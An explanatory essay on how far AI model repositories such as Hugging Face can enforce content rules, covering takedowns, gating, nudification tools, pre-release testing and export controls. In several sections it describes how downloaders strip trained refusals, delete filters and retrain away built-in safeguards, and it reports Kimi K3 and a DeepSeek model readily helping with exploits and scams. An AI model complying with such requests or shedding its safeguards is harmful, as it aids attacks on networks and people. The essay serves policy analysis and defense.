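# The limits of enforcing rules through AI model repositories

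## What a model repository controls and what it loses at download

An AI model repository is a website where developers publish machine-learning models and related files for others to find and download. Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016, runs the largest general-purpose one. GitHub, owned by Microsoft, mainly hosts ordinary software but also holds models and datasets, and Civitai specialises in image-generating models. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, treat all three as platforms for user-generated content, like video sites or social networks, except that an upload can be a tool as well as a piece of content.

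Hugging Face hosted about 300,000 models in August 2023. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users, according to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of the platform's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then online accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The other million or so had fewer than 200 downloads each, which left few people able to notice anything wrong with them.

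### The files, and who runs them

The main part of a release is the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in one or more large files, and anyone who has those files can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a much smaller file that changes what a larger model produces, for instance by teaching an image model to draw a particular person's face. It does nothing without the model it modifies. Developers also publish datasets, which are collections of examples for training or testing, and the code that loads and runs everything. The field calls all of these artifacts. They are ordinary computer files, so a copy works exactly as well as the original.

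An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for download. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests without ever holding the weights. The provider can log or refuse requests, close an account, or withdraw the model from everyone at once. The publisher of an open-weight model has none of these powers over a copy that someone else runs.

In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for hate speech, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. As Gorwa and Veale recount, visitors could download the model or try it in a demo on the site. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the demo and the one-click deployment.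 The staff then blocked access altogether. Nobody could then run GPT-4chan on Hugging Face's machines or download it from that page, but anyone who had already saved the file still had a working model.

### From upload to re-upload

Suppose a developer wants to publish a small language model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require her to be at least 13 and to supply basic details such as an email address, a username and a full name. Her upload creates a project page with the files and their revision history. The company has the most control over the model at this point, because it stores the only public copy, knows which account uploaded it, and may remove it whenever it has a concern. But it knows far less about what the model can do. Gorwa and Veale point out that a platform's operator often cannot see the data behind a model, so a problem may surface only once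 many people are using it.

The page then appears in Hugging Face's search, where visitors can filter for base models, adapters, finetunes (models that someone has trained further), quantizations (compressed versions) and merges (blends of several models). Hugging Face can make a page harder to find without changing its files. But its records of which model descends from which are incomplete because they rely on what uploaders declare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* relied on paid annotators to record the origins, architectures and training methods of 2,875 popular models because the platform's metadata often lacked this information.

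Anyone on the internet can download a model if the developer has left its page public and ungated. Hugging Face receives a request from an internet address, plus an account name if the visitor has logged in. Its statistics count at most one download per user, per model, per day. This count is a fair measure of interest, but it doesn't show whether the person who downloaded the model ran it, or for what purpose.

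Once downloaded, the file also sits on a disk that Hugging Face cannot reach, and running it requires neither an account nor a connection to the platform. In its terms, Hugging Face says it will make reasonable efforts to delete a user's repositories within 90 days of the user closing their account, but it expressly excludes copies that other users have made. A takedown still inconveniences some people who already use the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes automatic software that repeatedly downloads the same models. Such a program breaks when the model is removed, unless its owner has kept a local copy.

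Someone who downloads the model might then train it on medical texts, or remove its trained refusals to produce what the field calls a stripped model. Hugging Face doesn't see these changes when they are made on the user's own computer or a rented one. It can see training done through its own service, AutoTrain, which stores the results on the platform.

Some downloaders repackage a model by compressing it or converting it to a format that runs on an ordinary laptop. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which republishes other developers' models for use in a desktop program. It had 16.4% of all downloads, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Many people who run a model have therefore never visited its original page, and removing that page does not affect the version they use.

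The modified or repackaged copy then goes back online. If it is uploaded to Hugging Face under a different account, the company regains all its powers over it, provided that somebody recognises it. This is easy if the uploader names the parent model. Otherwise the model's page looks like that of an original work, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* had to count such models as originals when it traced where models came from.

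If the copy goes to another repository, Hugging Face can only ask that repository to act. Files also move to Hugging Face from other repositories. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a website run by volunteers who archive models deleted from Civitai. A visitor enters a model's name, its old link or its hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents) and gets links to one or more copies on Hugging Face. Deletion was Civitai's strongest tool, but it removed the models only from Civitai. Some destinations have nobody to ask, such as Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer service listed in Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 survey as having no known jurisdiction and no content policy.

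### Which tools act on what

After reviewing a report, Hugging Face can ask the uploader for changes, "unrank" the content, label it, remove or disable it, restrict interactions, or suspend or close the account, according to the policy text in *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* from ConductAtlas, a service that archives platforms' terms. The model's author has most of the control over gating and the country block.

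| Tool | Acts on | Leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | The files on one project page | Downloaded copies and copies on other pages |
| Unranking | The page's visibility in listings | The files, for anyone who has the link |
| "Not For All Audiences" label | The warning a visitor sees | The files |
| Gating | An account's access to the files | Copies that approved users hold or pass on |
| EU block | The visitor's internet address | Access through an address outside the EU |
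| Suspension or termination | One account | The person behind it |

Gating usually restricts access only loosely. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the gate is off by default, and when a model's author turns it on, Hugging Face approves requests automatically unless the author chooses to review them by hand. With automatic approval, anyone who logs in and shares a username and email address gets access. The author receives a list of usernames, email addresses and request times, and can also ask about a user's employer, country or purpose, but users don't have to prove their answers. The author can revoke a user's access at any time, but this only prevents future downloads. An author who uploads something abusive also has little reason to turn the gate on. Gorwa and Veale note that, since 2023, Hugging Face's policy has let its staff restrict access to a model themselves.

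The country block is a single line of settings that works only on a gated model and determines location from a user's internet address. SeanYoungxh, in *Hunyuan3D-2*, added that line to the page of a Tencent model that turns pictures into three-dimensional objects. A European who routes traffic through another continent appears to be there. Hugging Face prohibits using proxies or Tor, a network that hides a user's location, to get around its restrictions, but somebody has to enforce that rule too.

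No tool in the table acts directly on a person. A banned user can register again with a different email address, and the company then has to notice the new account. The closest approach is manual approval combined with a check outside the platform. Meta used this when it first released Llama 2, requiring applicants to request access on its own website. Even then, Meta could only choose who got the file directly from Meta. Whether a licence binds people who get the file from someone else is a separate legal question.

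### What Hugging Face forbids, and how it finds out

Hugging Face opened its model platform without any public terms. Its first terms, in May 2021, included little on moderation beyond a ban on misleading or unlawful content. The company wrote a content policy after the GPT-4chan affair, and in June 2023 replaced it with a much fuller one that covers models and datasets as well as comments.

Hugging Face's current list of restricted content covers hate speech, harassment, sexual content made without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, terrorist content, breaches of privacy and infringements of intellectual property (ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). It also includes malicious code and abuses of the platform itself, such as cryptomining, and Hugging Face reserves the right to act immediately against clear violations (ConductAtlas'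 *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). Before uploading content, users must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced in November 2025 that Hugging Face had added this duty after eSafety raised concerns about compliance with Australian law.

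Most of these categories are familiar from social media, where a moderator can look at a post and decide. A model is harder to judge because Hugging Face considers where it comes from, how its developer handles it and how people have used it, and that use mostly happens on other people's computers. The company therefore relies heavily on reports. The policy's list of sanctions starts at the point when the company receives a report, and Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes the company's approach to disputes between users and uploaders as "intervening only when necessary". According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a project from its page picks a reason and writes a description, and the site then opens a public discussion on that page.

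Hugging Face's response to a report can be mild. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member with the username no-mad told the owner of an application on the site that several reports had come in, and asked for guardrails against illegal uploads before the company took any further step. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, copyright holders can send a formal takedown notice, which Hugging Face publishes, and if the uploader files a valid objection, the claimant has 14 business days to take legal action. Users who disagree with a moderation decision can complain by email or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

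User reports miss some violations, even when the file names are explicit. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site whose stated purpose was to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which clearly breached the policy. The people who seek out such files are the least likely to report them. The Australian rules now require Hugging Face to enforce the uploaders' duty whether it learns of a breach from users or from its own safety work, but eSafety did not specify how much the company must do to look for breaches.

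### A change of owner

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) said the deal was expected to close in the first half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that this had not changed. A year before the deal, Hugging Face had reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because its founders wanted to stay independent (Nusca, *It's official*, 2026).

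Huang promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and that users could still choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. Nvidia has its own interest in that openness because it publishes more open models and data on Hugging Face than anyone else and sells the chips that run them. Huang also said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he made no commitment about the content policy or the number of people who enforce it. Hugging Face can already change its terms with ten days' notice.

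## The case for enforcing rules at model repositories

A repository can't control a file once someone has downloaded it, but it does decide whether to offer that file to the public on its site. Some researchers and regulators therefore want governments to enforce rules on AI models through repositories. eSafety compares platforms such as Hugging Face to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers" for the distribution of powerful models. Gorwa and Veale hope that repositories can become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point", meaning a company through which a state can influence many other people, in this case everyone who uploads or downloads models. Gorwa and Veale also document how unevenly repositories have enforced rules so far.

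### The argument from convenience

Most people looking for a model want a site with a search box, sample pictures and a download button. Gorwa and Veale quote users who preferred Civitai to Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what each model produced, although both sites had many of the same base models. In 2023 Civitai drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, compared with about 18 million for Hugging Face.

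A few sites also supply most of the files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied the public records of image models on Hugging Face and Civitai and found nearly 35,000 models for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most of these models were on Civitai, which is run by a single company in Boise, Idaho, so a regulator could have started there to reduce the downloads.

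Removing a file also takes little work. Once a staff member disables its page, nobody can get the file there. Pursuing the people who use the file means identifying each one.

If this is right, takedowns prevent a good deal of casual misuse. A teenager might make a fake nude of a classmate if a website could do it in a minute, but might not spend an evening looking for a file and installing the software to run it. eSafety has seen people use "nudify" models, which make a person in a photograph appear naked, against Australian school students. Supporters of takedowns accept that determined people will still find a copy. Their argument is much weaker for a skilled group that needs only one copy, for instance to attack a computer network.

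### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A repository can disable a page in seconds, but it may need substantial research to decide which pages to disable. Gorwa and Veale give two reasons why this decision is harder for models than for posts.

One argument for enforcing rules at model repositories is that a model contains content that nobody can see by opening the file. Language models memorise some of their training data. Researchers test for this by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. GPT-J, the open model that Kilcher turned into GPT-4chan, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale compare such a model to a compressed file. If anyone can easily get an illegal text out of it, they argue, hosting the model is much like hosting the text.

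A model can also produce things that were never in its training data, such as a biography pieced together from scattered facts or a real person's voice speaking new words. A moderator then has no original to compare the output with. British law on child abuse images is broad enough to cover data "capable of conversion" into an indecent fake photograph, and Gorwa and Veale think that some generative models would meet this definition. For intimate images of adults, they find it unclear at what point a court would treat a model like the images it can make.

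The other reason is that a model can have many uses. The same face-swapping program can make political satire and fake pornography. A moderator could judge it by what the uploader intended, what people have done with it, or what it is capable of doing. The uploader's intention is the easiest to check because it often appears in the model's name and description, but an uploader can hide it by making those sound innocent. Judging actual misuse requires evidence from outside the platform, and judging capability requires testing. If capability were enough for removal, a repository would have to take down many image editors that nobody designed for abuse.

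### How three platforms have handled hard cases

Rules against misuse can also restrict political speech. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that made Xi Jinping, China's leader, appear to sing, and a related project named after Winnie the Pooh. Its staff cited the underlying voice software's licence, which prohibited political activities. Hugging Face published a partly redacted complaint about the first project and none about the second, so Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether the complaint came from the software's developers, a state or somebody else. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. In 2021 a Beijing industry association cited Chinese law in asking GitHub to remove Xi voice models, but GitHub apparently declined to remove many of them worldwide.

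GitHub has dealt with dual-use software for longer. In October 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, after the US recording industry complained. It restored the program after a public outcry and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws that hackers were already using to attack Microsoft's email server. Security researchers objected because they normally publish such code after a fix is released. GitHub then consulted its users and adopted a narrower policy, aimed at cases where attackers use GitHub's servers to deliver malware.

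GitHub acted faster on DeepNude, a 2019 program that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. After an outcry, the creator withdrew it, but other people reverse-engineered it and uploaded copies to GitHub, which disabled them. GitHub left up a general face-swapping project whose developers had written that it was not for "inappropriate content", though for a while users had to log in to download it. But Gorwa and Veale still found several copies of DeepNude on GitHub in autumn 2023.

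Civitai started with almost no moderation, and its staff said they had copied its terms from a standard hosting agreement. When an artist complained about a model that imitated their style, Civitai replied by announcing a contest for the best imitation. In mid-2023 it banned sexual depictions of real people and began scanning uploaded images automatically. It promised that a human would review new images from models of real people, but it relied on uploaders to say that a model depicted a real person. Later that year, it introduced "bounties" that let users pay others to build a model of a specific individual. Gorwa and Veale warn that a site like this puts the means of abuse within easy reach of a stalker or former partner who has enough photographs.

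These cases support part of the argument for enforcement. Platforms can act within days, and even a reluctant one responds to pressure. According to 404 Media, Civitai eventually banned models of real people because payment processors insisted. But Gorwa and Veale picked a few well-known controversies on prominent platforms and did not measure whether any removal reduced misuse.

### Four practices and their limits

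Gorwa and Veale assess four methods that repositories have developed. The simplest is to make a model harder to reach, for instance by disabling its demo or requiring a login. This deters people who act on impulse, but not those willing to download the model. Collecting contact details that nobody verifies may be little more than what Gorwa and Veale call "friction theatre". Hugging Face's staff looked for a way to restrict GPT-4chan to researchers but couldn't find one.

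Another method is to rely on licences. Hugging Face has promoted OpenRAIL, a family of licences that prohibit particular uses of a model, such as predicting who will commit crimes. The share of its model pages with such a licence rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. Its content policy also prohibits breaches of an applicable licence, so Hugging Face can end up enforcing rules that other people wrote. It would have to decide, for example, whether a fake image is "realistic" enough to breach a licence. Gorwa and Veale are sceptical that a repository should enforce arbitrary licences when no rights holder has complained, and the Xi Jinping case illustrates why.

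Automated moderation includes filters that block certain requests and classifiers that check what a model produces. It can work while the model runs on the platform's servers, but users who download the model can usually delete the filter, because it is a separate piece of code. Classifiers also make many mistakes when context matters. Civitai's users complained that its system removed legitimate models and left up seriously harmful ones, including some that depicted children.

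The last practice is making policy in public, as GitHub did with its malware rules and Hugging Face did when its executives debated GPT-4chan on the model's page. This gives uploaders a chance to defend themselves, but a platform with millions of models cannot debate every decision. Hugging Face deleted the discussions about the Xi Jinping models along with the models.

Gorwa and Veale want repositories to get better at analysing models, partly with outside help. Repositories could scan model descriptions for suspicious words, train classifiers to flag pages for review, and hire staff to search for harmful models instead of waiting for reports. They could also publish templates for "evidence packs" that tell complainants what they need to show, such as which tests demonstrate that a model can cause a certain harm. Under EU law, a platform can become liable for illegal content if it has specific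 knowledge of it and fails to act quickly. A clear complaint about a post may be enough to establish that knowledge, but somebody may first have to run experiments on a model, and a small company can't do this for every complaint. Evidence packs would move some of this work to complainants, who may also lack the skills or money for it.

### The AI Forensics audit

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, ran experiments of this kind on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Spaces, small applications that users build and Hugging Face hosts. A visitor can run a model through a Space in a web browser without downloading anything.

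On 25 June, Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the image-editing Spaces that ranked highest in Hugging Face's default ordering. They gave nine of these models an AI-generated picture of a woman and a six-word request to make her topless, and seven did so. Bouchaud and Semenzin used no tricks to get around safeguards, and according to WIRED, most of the models were presented as general image editors. Because the woman did not exist, the test showed what the models could do without creating an abusive image of a real person.

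Bouchaud and Semenzin also collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained code to check the output, and none checked the user's request or the uploaded picture. The 3% figure does not measure how many harmful requests get through or how often Hugging Face removes model files. The method could also miss a filter that runs on an outside company's servers, and Bouchaud and Semenzin acknowledge that the language model may have misclassified some Spaces.

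To find out what people ask image-editing tools to do, researchers published Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

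Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not marketed theirs as sexual. It may not be one, because ChatGPT and Gemini refuse these requests but will remove a background, so a little-known Space may attract an unusually large share of the people whom other services have turned away. The researchers also recorded no account names or internet addresses, which protected users' privacy but meant they could not tell how many people had sent the requests. Nor could they tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Still, hundreds of attempts in a week are good evidence that people use convenient tools for abuse when they find them.

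Hugging Face did not initially answer WIRED's questions about moderation, though some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine contacted the company. A letter to Hugging Face from Senator Margaret Hassan (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026) describes a later reply. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards for image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said that it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked the company to explain by 20 August what it had tried and how many tools it had removed.

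Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a system. In a 5 August update to the web page of *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images, and had run it on Hugging Face. AI Forensics wants Hugging Face to deploy such a system. This would take less work than scanning every request, since each Space needs a test only when it appears or changes.

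Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) point out in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that people also make sexual images consensually, so the test has to check whether the person in the original picture is still identifiable in the result, as well as looking for nudity. Even then, it can detect that a Space could be used for abuse but can't establish whether the person consented. Hugging Face would still have to decide whether to remove the Space, restrict it or require its author to add a filter.

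Regulators are looking at the host as well as the tools' developers. France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for reporting illegal content, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026). In Australia, Hugging Face risks fines of up to A$49.5 million if it learns that uploaders have breached their new duty and does not enforce it, according to SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which the European Parliament approved in June 2026, targets the developers and users of such tools. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, sees the audit as a reason to look further upstream, because the tools need not be apps.

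The audit most strongly supports moderating Spaces. When Hugging Face shuts down a Space, it stops working for every visitor at once, even if the weights behind it can still be downloaded.

### If the files simply move

The main objection to takedowns is that the files move elsewhere, as when models banned by Civitai reappeared on Hugging Face. When Meta restricted its first LLaMA language model to researchers in 2023, somebody soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator. A takedown can also prompt people to make more copies. After Civitai tightened its rules, one user reported spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites, in case the site removed them.

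Supporters answer that enforcement is meant to reduce the number of people a model reaches, and that a file can lose most of its audience even if it remains available. Bouchaud and Semenzin note that people who make these images typically use online services instead of running a model themselves, which suggests that many of them would not bother with a file on BitTorrent. The Civitai models are a harder case because they ended up on another large, easily searchable platform. Limiting their audience would require several repositories to enforce similar rules. Gorwa and Veale expect that governments and campaigners could also put pressure on the payment, advertising and internet companies that uncooperative sites need, and perhaps drive the worst sites onto networks such as Tor. This would work only if, with each move, a site lost more casual users than it gained from people looking for banned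 models.

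## The case for deciding before release

Takedowns are least effective against a skilled group that needs only one copy of a dangerous model. Some researchers and officials therefore want the main decision made earlier, while the developer still holds every copy of the weights. The developer can then test the model, change it or decide not to publish it, and the decision applies to everyone. A repository gets involved only after somebody has judged the model safe enough to share.

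### Why a release is hard to undo

Nobody can delete a file from a stranger's disk, and one surviving copy is enough to put a model back online. A recall therefore works only if every holder complies. Suppose each person who downloaded a model had a 99% chance of deleting it on request, independently of the others. The chance that no copy survived would be about 37% with 100 holders and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 holders. The real odds are probably worse, because people who want a model for an attack are the least likely to delete it.

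A developer that publishes a model too early has no remedy if someone later discovers a dangerous ability, while one that waits too long can still publish. Waiting does delay the benefits of access, and even *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which favours matching a model's release to its risks, counts broad access to powerful models as a real contribution to research and innovation. But later discoveries of dangerous abilities are plausible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that a little further training, or more rounds of reasoning, can make a model much more capable than its developer advertised. Researchers still understand these hidden capabilities poorly in open-weight models.

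In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model that they ranked among the most powerful open models of the time. They withdrew it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, the tendency to produce abusive text. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Few developers could have reacted much faster. The case is better evidence about copying than about harm, because WizardLM 2 might have passed the test.

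The 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model had already shown that weights from a restricted release can also spread publicly. Meta shared the weights only with researchers, which reduced the number of people who could leak them, but it took only one leak to make them widely available.

### Where control still works

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by the legal site Lawfare, also treats publication as the point where developers lose control. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who advised on export controls, thinks they can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where a government can affect many people by acting on a few.

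Khawam's article opens with a case involving two hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers until 1 July. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could switch them off everywhere and later restore them, which Microsoft could not do with WizardLM 2.

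Computing power is another possible chokepoint, because training a leading model takes many advanced chips. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, describes how Chinese developers get around American controls by smuggling US-designed chips and using data centres in other countries. They also distil American models, which means training new models on their answers. In July 2026 the news site Semafor judged that export controls had kept China from developing full frontier models but not from developing efficient distilled versions.

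Distillation also reduces what a developer gains by hosting its model instead of releasing the weights. The weights stay on its servers, but customers can collect enough answers to reproduce some of the model's abilities. Khawam described February 2026 disclosures that documented such copying on an industrial scale in an earlier article for Just Security. A developer that hosts its model can at least look for customers who do this and close their accounts.

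### Testing and staged access

A developer can test a hosted model in roughly the form that users will get, but an open-weight model needs broader tests because other people can change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for developers to consider the whole range of versions that others might make, and treats worst-case testing as necessary before release.

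In a worst-case test, the developer's staff or outside auditors act as attackers and retrain a copy of the model to be as useful as possible for a particular kind of misuse, such as hacking or making biological weapons. They then compare its abilities with those of models that people can already use. If the retrained version is no better, publishing the model adds little to the danger. If it is much better, the developer can alter the model or keep it on its own servers. Outside auditors need the model's weights for this test, because access through a website would not let them make the changes that a downloader could.

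OpenAI tested deliberately retrained versions of its gpt-oss models before publishing the models. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no tests of modified versions in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models, and little shared infrastructure for running such tests. Some developers may test privately, but outsiders cannot tell which ones do.

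Even a careful test covers only the methods that the testers try. Someone who keeps the file can return to it in two years with better methods and cheaper computing power. A developer can allow for this by leaving a wide margin between the test results and the level it considers dangerous, but nobody knows how wide that margin should be.

Developers can also release a model in stages. They might first offer it as a hosted service, where they can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming turns up. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on an assessment of the model's risk. An article in Just Security takes a similar approach. Its author expects export controls on open models to be porous, and suggests choosing a mode of release to suit each model's risks instead of trying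 to keep particular people away from public information.

The hosted stage gives a developer the most control, but it may be brief. When the Chinese company Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users in October 2026, it planned to publish the weights less than two weeks later. Sharing weights with selected researchers is riskier than hosting, as Meta found with LLaMA, because the developer depends on every recipient to keep the file secure.

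A government could also require a licence to publish model weights. In the United States, this might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

### Removing dangerous material from training

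Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro after tests drew attention to the hacking skills of its predecessor, Kimi K3.

British and American government testers had tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at such work, and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed reported their conclusion that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. An attacker would not have needed to remove K3's refusals because, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without any resistance.

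Moonshot found that its models' hacking ability grew steadily with more training, although nobody had set out to teach them to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this ability to computer security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

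The company then compared the released model with a version trained on the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports scores for K3 and a competing open model.

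| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test. This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal might work better for subjects that overlap less with a model's ordinary uses.

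The figures also measure K3.1 Pro only as Moonshot released it. A worst-case test would measure how well it scores after someone trains it on the missing material. Maier still values the comparison because developers rarely publish one, and suggests that others could be asked to do so.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It did not promise to make the model harmless. The company says K3.1 Pro meets its own standard because the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that rarely gets a security review.

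This rule compares what the models can do, but doesn't account for a closed model's provider being able to turn attackers away. K3.1 Pro's size offers some protection, since few individuals have the hardware to run nearly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but an organised group could rent it. The rule also allows open models to be more dangerous each time closed ones improve.

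### How well built-in safeguards hold

People who download an open-weight model can leave out any separate filter, so the developer has to build protections into the weights, where other people can alter them.

Researchers have tried to make such protection harder to undo. One approach is tamper-resistant unlearning, which is training meant to erase a dangerous ability and make it hard to relearn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and ordinary training runs often take many thousands. These methods may stop a casual user, but they would only briefly delay someone who knows how to train a model.

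*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of changes, including compressing a model or merging it with another. Current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail under at least one of these changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives slightly more reason for hope, because major developers have begun to use tamper-resistant training and data filtering in models they release. But it also cites research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled safeguards, and describes their effectiveness against real attackers as uncertain.

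OpenAI's results with gpt-oss are compatible with these failures, because they suggest that the models could not do great harm even after hostile retraining. A model like that can be safe to publish with weak safeguards, but fewer open models will be as they become more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that some models might enable serious misuse if their developers published the weights, even with safeguards. For now, keeping the weights private is the only dependable precaution for such a model.

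### Developers in other countries

The main objection to this approach is that developers in other countries make their own decisions. If every American company withheld a dangerous model but a Chinese company published an equivalent one, people everywhere could download it. Standards already differ widely. CNAS cites tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request from US government testers for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

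Governments have limited means of preventing this. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. A country that lost the lead could still delay a particular release, but it would have less influence over the companies that had overtaken its own.

Supporters reply that there are far fewer developers of frontier models than holders of copies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) names three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, as the open competition to OpenAI and Anthropic. When the US government considered reporting rules for the most advanced models in 2024, its export agency estimated that few firms had such models, according to the think tank CEPA. Hugging Face alone, by contrast, has millions of users. The developers have offices, investors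 and a continuing need for chips, so a government can find them and has something to offer or withhold, which makes them much easier to influence than an anonymous person with a copy on a hard drive.

Even when there are few developers, a single exception can undermine the approach. If ten companies could each build a dangerous model and each had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten would withhold theirs is only about 35%. Moonshot's own figures show how this can happen within one country. On its hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat the released K3.1 Pro by almost five percentage points, so an attacker who wanted the more capable open model could choose DeepSeek's.

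An agreement between governments would help, and the Chinese government is less committed to openness than its companies' releases suggest. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. The same month, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. The draft targets hacking tools, and its effect on a general-purpose model that can hack would depend on how officials interpreted it.

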